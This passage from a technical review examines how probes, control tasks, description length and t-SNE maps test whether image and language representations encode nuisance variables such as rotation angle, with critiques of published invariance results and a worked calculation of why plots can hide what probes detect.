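The large nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that its small advantage on real tags may come from the probe rather than the representation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it didn't reliably help.

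Researchers still use control tasks; *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, builds one for a new dataset. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe has relied on irrelevant features. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a claim that the property is present, but it isn't evidence that the property is absent.

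The method has drawbacks even for language. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a simple lookup table is the best solution to the control task, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that seemed the most selective by another measure, but its 74% accuracy on random tags would have ranked it as the least selective. The researchers therefore questioned the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random tags easier to learn.

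For rotated digits, the memorisation problem largely disappears because the equivalent of a distinct word is a source image, and step 2 ensures that no source image is in both the training and test parts. If each source image had a random label, every probe would have an expected accuracy of 0.20 on new source images, and selectivity would be the accuracy minus 0.20. Training on shuffled angles still takes little effort and can catch mistakes in the split or the code. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent as controls.

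Controls are more useful when the unwanted attribute correlates with the target, as age does with income. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a suitable control for its probes, which predict whether a language model's internal state will work when copied into another run. Success depends partly on the state's position in the text, so the control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control. In the earlier invented example, where income alone predicts age with 70% accuracy, a researcher could shuffle age within each income group. A probe trained on the shuffled ages could still reach 70%, so any accuracy above that on the real ages would reflect information about age beyond what income provides.

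### Description length and usable information

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work, as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that two people both have the representations, and one must send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to implement, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without compression. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. For K classes, the total length is

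L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in the next block),

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first t_i labels gives to the next block. If a probe learns the pattern from a few examples, the later blocks are cheap to send. A second version, the variational code, instead adds the cost of sending the probe's weights to the cost of the labels.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the variational codes took 85 and 470 kilobits, respectively. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Description length was also more stable across random seeds. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second, by 97.48% to 97.31%, and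 with another it was more accurate on the second, by 97.48% to 97.38%. The description lengths ranked the two layers the same way for all five seeds.

For 10,000 images at five equally common angles, sending the angles without compression takes 23,219 bits. If each image's angle is chosen independently, the representation contains no information about it, and the researcher fixes the procedure in advance, the chance of saving k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A total saving of just 20 bits would therefore be strong evidence that the representation contains some information about the angle. But a faint trace of the angle may produce no saving at all, because the first probes in the sequence train on very little data, and their poor predictions can add more bits than the later probes save.

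Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe should be simple. If the aim is to measure mutual information, a probe with a lower log loss on new data gives a tighter lower bound. They argue that, in these terms, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the representation encoding what the task requires.

Their experiments also show that a strong probe can miss information. They compared BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, with fastText, which always gives a word the same vector. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about parts of speech, because each one also identifies the word. But in six of eleven languages, the best of 50 probes extracted slightly less information from BERT than from fastText, with a shortfall of 0.13 bits in Turkish. The probes missed this information because their training data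 was limited.

Under the same theory, an encoder that makes the angle practically unreadable may not have removed any information about it. If the encoder gives every image at every angle its own vector, each vector identifies its image and so contains as much information about the angle as the pixels do, even if the vectors for two angles differ only in the tenth decimal place. Pimentel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about language models and recommend that researchers study how easy information is to extract.

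Usable information measures how much information about a variable a chosen family of probes can extract from a representation. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when a computation puts information into a more convenient form. Xu and colleagues demonstrated the difference with videos of digits moving by fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't be used to recover the order of the frames. Usable information, measured with a neural network that predicts one frame from another, could be used to recover the order when the frames were less than nine steps apart.

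*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a linear probe may extract little about a variable that the representation encodes in a very nonlinear form. If the nonlinear probe family contains the linear one, and both include probes that ignore the representation, the linear probe's usable information is at most the nonlinear probe's, which is at most the mutual information. Reporting both probes therefore shows whether the angle is easy to read or needs more computation.

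A test of whether a nuisance has been removed needs the strongest probe the researcher can train, because the error to avoid is a false negative and weak probes make one more likely. If the representation is independent of a balanced nuisance, no probe can be expected to beat chance on new source images, so the usual worry about strong probes doesn't apply. The strongest probe is the one with the lowest validation loss, which isn't always the largest, since large probes can overfit. A linear probe is enough only if the researcher is concerned solely with what a linear classifier could use. Control tasks and description length are better suited to testing whether a model has organised a property in an accessible way, which is the question they were developed for.

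### Baselines

A probe trained on the raw pixels shows whether the method can detect the angle. The pixels hold at least as much information about the angle as any representation computed from them. If the probe can't predict the angle from the pixels either, it may be too weak, and chance accuracy on the representation is little evidence that the encoder removed the angle. A probe can still be more accurate on the representation than on the pixels, which would show that the encoder has made the angle easier for that kind of probe to read.

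The second baseline is an untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights. Such encoders can preserve a lot of information. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the layers above them with an untrained network. A linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. Voita and Titov found a larger gap when they probed for phrase types, with 86.4% for the trained first layer and 77.6% for a random one.

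In those studies, a high score for the untrained network weakens the claim that training created the information. A test of removal uses the untrained network's score as its baseline. If a probe predicts the angle with 0.90 accuracy from an untrained encoder and 0.35 from the trained one, training has made the angle much harder to read, although some information about it remains. If both accuracies are 0.35, the architecture may account for the low figure. Measuring what a particular invariance method adds also requires an encoder trained on the same rotated digits without that method. The two encoders need representations of the same size and an equally thorough search for the best probe.

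## Published studies that used both checks on rotated images

Jaiswal and colleagues at the University of Southern California made the most thorough use of both checks on rotated images. In papers from 2018 and 2019, they proposed several ways to remove a nuisance variable and tested them on the same set of rotated digits. Each time, they trained a two-layer probe on the finished representation and drew t-SNE plots coloured by angle.

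### An encoder with two outputs

In *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018), Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder that turns each image into two vectors. A classifier predicts the digit from the first vector alone. A decoder reconstructs the image from both, but some values of the first are randomly set to zero before it receives them, so the second is a more reliable source. The rotation angle helps with reconstructing the image but not with classifying the digit, so training should push it into the second vector. They also trained two networks to predict each vector from the other, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail, which discourages it from storing the same information in both. The method needs no angle labels. After training, the first vector serves as the representation and should not encode the angle.

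To test this, they trained a two-layer probe to predict the angle from the first vector. Its accuracy is the nuisance accuracy, which the papers write as A_z or s-accuracy. In a longer version from 2019, *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal and colleagues compared their method with four others, all of which use the angle labels during training:

- NN+MMD penalises the encoder if the sets of vectors for different angles differ, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy.
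- VFAE, the variational fair autoencoder, uses the same penalty and also gives the encoder the angle as an input, so that it has less reason to store it.
- CVIB, the conditional variational information bottleneck, limits an estimate of the mutual information between representation and angle.
- CAI, controllable adversarial invariance, trains an adversary to predict the angle and trains the encoder to defeat it.

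They also tested a plain classifier with only an encoder and a digit predictor, and their own method without the two networks that keep the vectors separate.

| Method | Nuisance accuracy (chance 0.20) | Digit accuracy at the five training angles | Digit accuracy at ±55° | Digit accuracy at ±65° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.586 | 0.974 | 0.826 | 0.674 |
| NN+MMD | 0.531 | 0.970 | 0.831 | 0.665 |
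| VFAE | 0.468 | 0.951 | – | – |
| CVIB | 0.428 | 0.960 | 0.819 | 0.674 |
| Their method without the separating networks | 0.409 | 0.972 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| CAI | 0.384 | 0.958 | 0.829 | 0.663 |
| Their full method | 0.338 | 0.977 | 0.856 | 0.696 |

VFAE has no results at the new angles because its encoder accepts only the angle categories it was trained on.

The full method did best, but its representation, the first vector, still encoded the angle. A probe accuracy of 0.338 is far above chance for a test set of any reasonable size, and by Fano's inequality it implies at least 0.075 bits of information about the angle. A probe on the second vector, which was meant to hold the angle information, reached 0.77, so much of that information was encoded there.

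The table gives no spreads, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 0.384 and 0.338 would remain after a second training run. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018), criticised the missing standard deviations and asked how many independent runs there were. Another reviewer called almost all the tasks "toyish" and asked for tests on richer data.

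### A clean map beside an accuracy of 0.338

The 2018 paper also has a t-SNE map of the first vector for digits rotated 55 degrees in either direction. Jaiswal and colleagues write that it "shows no clustering by the rotation angle". In the plain classifier's map of the same digits, some digits form several clusters that correspond to different angles.

The clean map and the accuracy of 0.338 describe different images, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The map shows images rotated by ±55 degrees, angles the encoder never saw in training. The 2018 table doesn't list the angles used to test the probe, but the group's later papers give the same 0.338 for the five training angles, from −45 to 45 degrees. Two positions 110 degrees apart should be easier to distinguish than five positions 22.5 degrees apart, but an encoder may handle unfamiliar angles quite differently from the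 ones it learned. A direct comparison would need either a map of the five training angles coloured by angle or a probe that distinguishes 55 from −55 degrees. The paper includes a map of the whole rotated-digit set, but it is described only as showing that the first vector groups almost perfectly by digit.

The t-SNE maps and the probe gave the same ordering of the two encoders. The angle was visible in the map for the plain classifier, which had a nuisance accuracy of 0.586, but not in the map for the new method, which had 0.338. The maps seem to have shown a strong dependence on the angle but missed a weaker one.

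The group's chair images give a cleaner example of the disagreement. The dataset has 1,393 chair models, each rendered from 31 directions around the chair and at two heights. The target is the chair model, and the nuisance is the direction, grouped into front, left, right and back, so chance is 0.25. The probe's accuracy on orientation was 0.70 for the plain classifier and 0.34 for the new method. Jaiswal and colleagues report that the t-SNE map of the first vector showed no grouping by orientation. The map and the probe used the same four orientations, so a difference in angles can't explain why the map showed no grouping while the probe beat chance.

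As a third check, the researchers trained a new decoder to redraw each image from the first vector alone, and wrote that the redrawn digits contain no information about the angle. The vector itself must contain some, because the nuisance accuracy is 0.338. The results probably differ because such a decoder is trained to minimize average error. If the vector makes one angle only slightly more probable than the others, the drawing with the smallest average error is close to a blend of all five angles, and it hardly changes from one angle to the next.

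The two versions describe another result differently. In photographs of 38 faces under five kinds of lighting, the nuisance accuracy for lighting was 0.24, compared with 0.60 for the plain classifier and 0.20 for chance. The 2018 paper calls this "complete removal of lighting information", and the 2019 version calls it "nearly complete removal", which fits better because 0.24 is still above chance.

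### Two methods that reached chance

Later in 2019, the group published two methods whose nuisance accuracy on the rotated digits was at chance. In *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2019) multiply each coordinate of the encoder's output by a number between 0 and 1. A separate network learns these numbers, called the mask, so that an adversary can't predict the angle from the masked vector. Nuisance accuracy averaged 0.201 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.001. In the t-SNE plot of the unmasked vectors, each digit's cluster contained distinct groups for the different angles. After masking, the digits still formed clusters, but the angles were evenly mixed.

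This is a well-designed use of a map, because the unmasked vectors show that t-SNE can reveal the angle in this encoder. The mask is the weak point, because multiplying a coordinate by any nonzero number is reversible and so removes nothing in exact arithmetic. The paper acknowledges this but argues that rounding errors in real computers erase the information. However, ordinary floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits whatever their size, so rounding removes little unless the mask value is extremely close to zero. A mask value of 0.001 would leave the information almost intact but make it hard for a probe to use, unless the researcher first standardised the coordinates. The result of 0.201 is therefore much stronger evidence if the probe received standardised coordinates.

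The other method, from *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, keeps the two vectors of the 2018 design and adds noise to limit how much information about the image the first can hold. Jaiswal and colleagues report that its best version had a nuisance accuracy of 0.200, with a standard deviation of 0.000 over five runs, which they describe as perfect invariance. In the t-SNE maps, the second vector formed clusters by angle and the first did not.

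### What chance accuracy with no spread can mean

The lack of any spread is odd, because probes that predict at random should differ a little from run to run. The paper doesn't list the probes' individual predictions, so the explanations here are inferences.

If five probes each guessed at random, separately for each of 10,000 test images, their accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 0.004. The chance that the spread of the five accuracies would round to 0.000 is less than one in a thousand. If the test set contained 10,000 digits at all five angles, or 50,000 images, the chance would still be only one or two in a hundred. The probes were therefore probably not guessing separately for each image.

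A probe that predicts the same angle for every image would explain the result. If a fifth of the test images are at each angle, such a probe has an accuracy of exactly 0.200, whichever angle it predicts. This can happen because the representation contains no information about the angle, so no prediction is better than any other. It can also happen because the probe's training failed, for example if the learning rate was too low or the useful coordinates were too small.

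Alternatively, the encoder may give the same vector to all five copies of a digit, which would fix the accuracy at 0.20. This would be real invariance, but it is possible only if the probe received the vectors without the noise that the method adds.

Both explanations work only if the test set has equal numbers of images at each angle. The 2018 paper describes rotating each image by one randomly chosen angle, while the longer 2019 version appears to describe rotating each image by all five. With one random angle for each of 10,000 images, a given angle's share would typically differ from 0.200 by a few thousandths, so a result of exactly 0.200 in every run fits the 2019 description better.

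The missing spread is therefore not extra evidence of invariance, because both a working probe and a failed one can produce it. A table of how often the probe gave each answer would show whether it always gave the same one. Training an identical probe on the second vector, where the t-SNE plot shows the angle, would show whether the probe could learn. In the same paper, two-layer probes scored well above chance on the representations from VFAE and CVIB, which is some indirect reassurance that the probe could learn.

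The method also allows a check that probes can't provide. Its noise has a form for which the information that the first vector Z holds about the image X can be written as

I(Z;X) = −E[log |det S(X)|],

where S(X) is the matrix that sets the size of the noise for each image, and E is the average over images. The formula is exact only for an infinite sum of noise terms, which the researchers cut short in practice. As in Achille and Soatto's bound, the first vector can't hold more about the angle than I(Z;X) minus what it holds about the digit. The digit accuracy of 0.981 implies at least 3.13 bits about the digit, again by Fano's inequality. If I(Z;X) came to 3.3 bits, for example, at most 0.17 bits would be left for the angle. The results tables list accuracies instead of this figure, although it would have supported the claim of invariance better than any of them.

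When the unwanted attribute is unbalanced, chance accuracy is even weaker evidence that the representation doesn't encode it. On the income data, Jaiswal and colleagues call their 2019 model completely invariant to age because the probe's accuracy was 0.67, the share of the larger age group. The representation could still encode age, as the earlier example with 80% upright images showed, and balanced accuracy would have been a better test.

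### Old encoders with new nuisance accuracies

The group's papers give different nuisance accuracies for three competing methods on the same dataset. The table compares the accuracies in *Unified Adversarial Invariance* with those in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, which also gives standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Earlier nuisance accuracy | Later nuisance accuracy | Digit accuracies |
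|---|---|---|---|
| NN+MMD | 0.531 | 0.380 ± 0.011 | Identical |
| VFAE | 0.468 | 0.389 ± 0.076 | 0.951, then 0.953 |
| CVIB | 0.428 | 0.382 ± 0.005 | Identical |

The paper that claims perfect invariance also uses the lower figures for VFAE and CVIB. Neither results section explains the change. For VFAE, the drop could be chance, since the new standard deviation is about as large. But the drop is nine standard deviations for CVIB and nearly fourteen for NN+MMD.

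The digit accuracies for NN+MMD and CVIB match the earlier ones to three decimal places at the training angles, at ±55 degrees and at ±65 degrees. New encoders would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the group probably kept the old encoders or their digit results and trained new probes. If the encoders were the same, the choice of probe changed NN+MMD's nuisance accuracy by 0.151, more than three times the gap between CAI and the group's own method in 2018. It also moved NN+MMD from the worst of the four competing methods to the best, by a narrow margin.

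If one probe predicts the angle with 0.531 accuracy on new images and a later probe reaches only 0.380 on the same encoder, the later probe has missed some of the information the encoder holds about the angle. Unless the 0.531 figure was a mistake, it is the one to use when judging how much of that information NN+MMD removed.

### Chairs and faces

In the later papers, both new methods also reached chance on the chairs, with a nuisance accuracy of 0.25 and a spread of 0.00. Jaiswal and colleagues also tested the noise-based method on Multi-PIE, a set of face photographs. They used 264 people, photographed at five angles between −30 and 30 degrees and under four kinds of lighting. The target is the person's identity.

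| Method | Identity accuracy | Accuracy for pose (chance 0.20) | Accuracy for lighting (chance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, trained to hide pose | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| VFAE, trained to hide pose | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| CVIB, trained to hide pose | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| The 2018 method | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| The noise-based method | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

CAI's result is the most striking because it shows that a method can train against a probe and still leave the nuisance variable easy to predict. CAI's encoder was trained against an adversary that only predicted the pose, yet a new probe could predict the pose almost perfectly. On the chairs, CAI's nuisance accuracy was 0.69, only slightly below the plain classifier's 0.70.

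### Digit accuracy at new angles

The digit accuracies at ±55 and ±65 degrees test whether removing the angle helps with the task, which was the reason for removing it. At 65 degrees, the noise-based method did best with 0.732, followed by the masking method with 0.730, the 2018 method with 0.696 and the plain classifier with 0.674. This supports the view that suppressing the angle helps a classifier work at new angles.

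But nuisance accuracy doesn't reliably predict gains in digit accuracy. In the first table, CAI had a much lower nuisance accuracy than the plain classifier (0.384 against 0.586) but was slightly worse at recognising digits turned by 65 degrees. A simpler version of the noise-based method, which limits the first vector but has no second one, had the same nuisance accuracy as the full version (0.200) but a lower digit accuracy at 65 degrees (0.707 against 0.732). The second vector must therefore have helped in a way the probe couldn't measure.

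Even the best model's score dropped from 0.981 at the training angles to 0.732 at 65 degrees. An encoder that gave a digit the same vector at every angle would show no drop, so any invariance this encoder has within the training range doesn't extend to 65 degrees. But the encoder may lose information about the digit at unfamiliar angles because it fails to detect the strokes, so the drop doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the angle.

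### The rotation probe in SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen et al., 2020) reported that the result of a rotation probe can depend on which layer is probed. The paper introduced SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled photographs. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping them and changing the colours, and trains a network to give both copies similar vectors. The network has an encoder followed by a smaller network called the projection head. The training objective applies to the head's output, but users normally discard the head and keep the encoder's output.

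For this experiment, they also rotated the copies by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees during training, which encourages the network to ignore rotation. They then trained a nonlinear probe on each of the two layers, which both output 2,048 numbers per image. They ran similar tests for other alterations.

| What the probe predicts | Chance | Accuracy before the head | Accuracy after the head |
|---|---|---|---|
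| Rotation | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or reduced to edges | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The representation people use, taken before SimCLR's projection head, still contained a great deal of information about rotation. Probing only the head's output would miss this, because accuracy there was just 0.6 points above chance. That difference would be about 1.4 standard errors with 10,000 independent test images and about three with 50,000, so whether it is meaningful depends on the size of the test set. Colour was still easy to recover from the head's output.

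The paper also has t-SNE maps of both layers, which show that ten object classes are better separated before the head. The maps don't show how the images are arranged by rotation, so in this study only the probe tests whether the layers encode rotation.

### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

In recent studies, researchers often probe for rotation because they want the encoder to keep it. *seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025) compares encoders on computer-generated views of 3D objects. It reports how well a probe predicts an object's rotation from one view and the change in rotation between two views, measured by R², the share of variance that the prediction explains.

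Three methods designed to ignore differences between views still encoded a good deal of information about rotation. When a probe predicted rotation from a single view, R² was 0.25 for BYOL, 0.36 for VICReg and 0.54 for SimCLR. When it predicted the change in rotation between two views, R² was 0.12, 0.20 and 0.35. Seq-JEPA, which receives the change in rotation as an input during training, scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two tasks. The BYOL scores show that the choice of prediction task can halve the apparent amount of information.

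Ghaemi and colleagues also used UMAP to map seq-JEPA's representations. When they coloured the map of single views by angle, it showed smooth gradients within each object class, which agreed with the high probe scores. Seq-JEPA also combines several views into one summary vector, which the researchers expect to contain less information about rotation. They coloured the map of these vectors only by class, and took its tighter clusters as a sign that this information had probably been reduced. That map has the same limitation as the one by Foix Romero and colleagues, because the points within a tight class cluster can still be arranged by angle.

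Papers still use t-SNE maps coloured by angle, though some now add measurements. *Rotation-Aware Point-Cloud Embeddings for Vision-Based In-Hand Reorientation* (2026), on robots that turn objects in their grip, labels its t-SNE maps "qualitative". It also tests how the representation moves, which neither a pooled map nor a probe can do, by measuring the direction of movement as a peach, a Rubik's cube or a tuna can turns about one axis.

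*LocaLeJEPA* (2026) plots two rotation angles on the surface of a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Each point's position comes from the true angles or from a probe's predictions, and the plots are, in the paper's words, "not a direct embedding of the encoder features themselves". The torus would appear even if the probe's predictions were useless, so only the errors in the points' positions are informative. The researchers trained probes on 10, 50, 100, 500 and 5,182 labelled images. The predictions were widely scattered when there were few labels and moved closer to the true angles as the number increased. A probe's failure after training on ten labels is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has discarded rotation.

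Two studies from 2026 probed the image encoders of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) gave a linear probe the representations of a handwritten character before and after rotation. The probe chose among nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees, so chance accuracy was 11.1%. The test characters came from scripts that the probe had not seen.

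| Encoder | Average accuracy | Accuracy at 50° | Accuracy at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.3% | 82.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.3% | 64.1% | 99.8% |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 68.1% | 99.1% |
| SigLIP | 78.3% | 64.0% | 100.0% |

All four encoders clearly retain the angle, at least when the probe receives the representations of both the rotated character and its upright version. Qiu and colleagues also measured how similar these two representations were. For SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two stayed relatively similar even at large angles, yet the probe could still predict the angle. High similarity between the representations of an image and its rotated copy therefore does not show that the angle is gone.

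The near-perfect results at 90 degrees may arise because the probe detects pixel blending rather than orientation. A quarter turn only moves pixels to new places, while a turn of 50 degrees requires blending neighbouring pixels, which changes the edges of the strokes. The same could happen with MNIST digits, where only the upright ones are not blended. Qiu and colleagues point out that turning photographs by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees leaves blank corners, so they used quarter turns for their main tests on photographs. The characters have white backgrounds, which avoided this problem.

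When Qiu and colleagues asked the full Qwen2.5-VL-7B model whether one character was a rotated version of another, it was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised only 2% of the true pairs. They conclude that the model fails to use the rotation information in its encoder. However, the probe only had to find the angle, while the model also had to decide whether the characters matched. The results also depended on how the question was worded. With a multiple-choice version, the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised 89% of the true pairs, up from 13%, but it also wrongly accepted most of the false ones.

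Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, compared probes and models more closely. They used photographs of 73 products on a turntable and tested three models from the Qwen and InternVL families. Each probe was linear and was tested on objects that were not in its training set. Scores run from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Task | Score from the image encoder | Score from the model's last layer before it answers |
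|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 98.0 to 98.6 | 100 |
| Has it turned by a small, medium or large amount? | 28.0 to 30.2 | 15.4 to 31.5 |
| Which of nine angles has it turned by? | 15.0 to 20.1 | 13.0 to 15.7 |

The first task is easier than it looks because the turntable provides only one photograph for each position. A pair with no rotation is presumably the same photograph twice, so the probe only has to detect that the two representations are identical. Its success shows that the representation changes when the object turns, but not that it encodes the size of the turn. On the second task, a score of 28 to 30 means an accuracy of about 52% to 53%, compared with 33% for guessing. With randomly assigned labels, the scores were slightly below zero, so the probes were not just memorising objects.

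Wang and colleagues then compared the probes with the models' answers. In the last layer, the probe and the part of the model that produces the answer both apply a linear function to the same vector. On the second task, the probe scored 17 to 19 points higher than the model did, so the models had information about the size of the rotation that their answers didn't reflect. When the researchers gave the models a text summary of the rotation, decoded from the models' own image encoders, accuracy rose on all eight tasks.

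The low scores for exact angles are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues take them as a sign that less information can be recovered at finer detail, which is true for their linear probes. But before training the probes on the image encoder, they reduced each pair of vectors to the absolute differences between their coordinates. This discards the direction of each change and any information about the angle that depends on it. A nonlinear probe given both full vectors might recover the exact angle better.

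## Why a plot can look clean when a probe succeeds

A t-SNE map and a probe can give different results for the same representations because they combine the coordinates differently. On Jaiswal and colleagues' chair images, the map showed no grouping by orientation, yet a probe predicted orientation better than chance. t-SNE uses only the distances between representations, and each distance adds up the differences over all coordinates with equal weight. A probe learns its own weights, so it can rely on the few coordinates that encode the nuisance variable or combine weak signals spread across thousands of coordinates.

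### The same shift in 16 and in 2,048 dimensions

Suppose an encoder outputs d numbers for each image, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 1. Half the images are upright and half are turned. Turning an image shifts the average representation by a distance of 4 in a fixed direction. The shift may lie along a single coordinate or be spread across all of them. If it is spread evenly across 2,048 coordinates, each one shifts by only 4/√2,048, or about 0.088.

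The best linear probe sums the coordinates with weights proportional to the shift. If we scale the weights so that the sum has a variance of 1 within each group, the two group means are 4 apart, and the best threshold is 2 standard deviations from each. The probe's accuracy is the share of each Gaussian on the correct side of this threshold, which is 97.7%. This calculation doesn't involve the number of dimensions, so the accuracy is the same in 16 dimensions as in 2,048.

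Distances behave differently. Take one upright image with representation x and compare it with every other representation z:

‖x − z‖² = Σ_k (x_k − z_k)².

1. Each coordinate contributes 2 on average, so in 2,048 dimensions the other upright images have an average squared distance of 4,096. For turned images the average is 16 higher, the square of the shift.
2. These squared distances vary a lot from one image z to the next. The noise in z contributes 2d to the variance, and its product with the noise in x contributes about 4d. The standard deviation is √(6 × 2,048), or about 111, so the shift of 16 is only 0.14 standard deviations.
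3. Suppose t-SNE has 1,000 points and a perplexity of 30, so that it attends to roughly the nearest 3%. The cut-off for the nearest 3% is about 1.88 standard deviations below the overall average of 4,104, at a squared distance of 3,895.
4. About 3.5% of the upright images and 2.5% of the turned ones are closer than this. The share of upright images among the neighbours is therefore 3.5/(3.5 + 2.5), or 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

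The calculation assumes that squared distances are Gaussian with the same spread in both groups. It also uses the average shift of 16 for every image, although an image near the boundary between the groups has more neighbours from the other side. These approximations have little effect in 2,048 dimensions but matter in 16 dimensions, so the table accounts for them.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of squared distances | Shift of 16, in standard deviations | Share of the nearest 3% with the same nuisance value | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
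|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.8 | 1.6 | Over 90% | 97.7% |
| 128 | 28 | 0.58 | About three quarters | 97.7% |
| 2,048 | 111 | 0.14 | 58% | 97.7% |

The random spread in squared distances hides the shift. Their large average doesn't, since adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. To stay equally visible, the squared shift must grow in proportion to √d, so the shift itself must grow in proportion to d^(1/4). A shift of 4 in 16 dimensions is about as visible as one of 13.5 in 2,048. Arora and colleagues' guarantee that t-SNE separates Gaussian clouds requires the same rate of growth. High dimension alone therefore doesn't hide clusters, and the two Gaussians that Bergam and colleagues mapped stayed visible in 4,000 dimensions.

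A map of the 2,048-dimensional example may still show partial separation. At a perplexity of 30, the share of neighbours with the same nuisance value rises from 58% with 1,000 points to about 61% with 10,000 and 63% with 100,000, because the neighbours are drawn from a smaller and closer fraction of the data. Raising the perplexity lowers this share. t-SNE can also combine many weak imbalances among neighbours. Li and Mossel note that, with a large enough exaggeration factor, the early phase works like spectral clustering, which finds groups from the pattern of links across the whole dataset. Whether a 58 to 42 split produces a visible pattern therefore depends on the run. Counting neighbours over thousands of images would detect the imbalance more reliably than looking at the map.

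Reducing the data with PCA first would help in this example. The shift raises the variance in its direction from 1 to 5, so PCA would keep that direction and discard most of the noise. But an encoder can store the nuisance in a direction with very little variance. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 and turning an image shifts that coordinate by 0.04. A probe on standardised coordinates is again right 97.7% of the time, but the shift adds only 0.0016 to the squared distances. The shift would be invisible in the plot even with only 16 other coordinates of variance 1, and PCA would discard the coordinate that contains it.

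### Chest X-rays

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found both clean plots and successful probes in medical imaging, although their plots used PCA rather than t-SNE. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, they studied six models that learn from X-rays and written reports. When they coloured PCA plots of the representations by the patients' sex, race and age, they saw no clear patterns. They then trained three kinds of probe to predict the same attributes, keeping all of a patient's images in the same data split.

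One of these probes, k-nearest neighbours, predicts an image's attribute from the images closest to it, so it relies on the same kind of distances as t-SNE. The table gives some of the results as AUC. This is the probability that a probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and attribute | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | Probe with one hidden layer |
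|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-CLIP, race | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| CXR-CLIP, age | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Biovil, race | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| MedCLIP, sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The CXR-CLIP results fit the calculation well. A weighted sum of the coordinates predicts race with an AUC of 0.82, while distances are of little use. Sourget and colleagues also compared the average representations of different patient groups and found small differences over many dimensions, which a probe can add up. The results for the other two models show that a linear probe can also miss information.

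Another chest X-ray study, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined 127,118 images by plotting each group's distribution along one PCA or t-SNE axis at a time. For one of the two models, men and women differed clearly along all four main PCA axes. Group differences were generally harder to see along the t-SNE axes, partly because the orientation of a t-SNE map is somewhat arbitrary.

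### When the target dominates the map

Strong target clusters can hide a nuisance variable, such as rotation angle, even when the representation has few dimensions. If an encoder separates the ten digits widely, almost all the neighbours of an upright 7 are other 7s. t-SNE then doesn't pull upright 7s towards upright 1s, so the upright images can't form a separate region. The angle can show up only within each digit's cluster, where the same two dimensions must also represent handwriting style. When the points are coloured by angle, the map as a whole looks like ten clusters of mixed colours.

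*Conditional t-SNE* (Kang, García García and colleagues, 2019) describes a small example with 1,000 points in ten dimensions. The first four dimensions contain five tight clusters, the next two contain four other clusters, and the last four contain noise. An ordinary t-SNE map shows the five clusters, only some of which split visibly into smaller ones. The paper's method takes the labels of the five clusters as input, then strengthens the repulsion between points with the same label and weakens it between points with different labels. The new map shows the four hidden clusters, each containing points with all five labels.

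For the rotated digits, the known labels would be the digits. If the method were given the angles instead, it would mix them by design, so the plot couldn't show whether the representation still encodes the angle.

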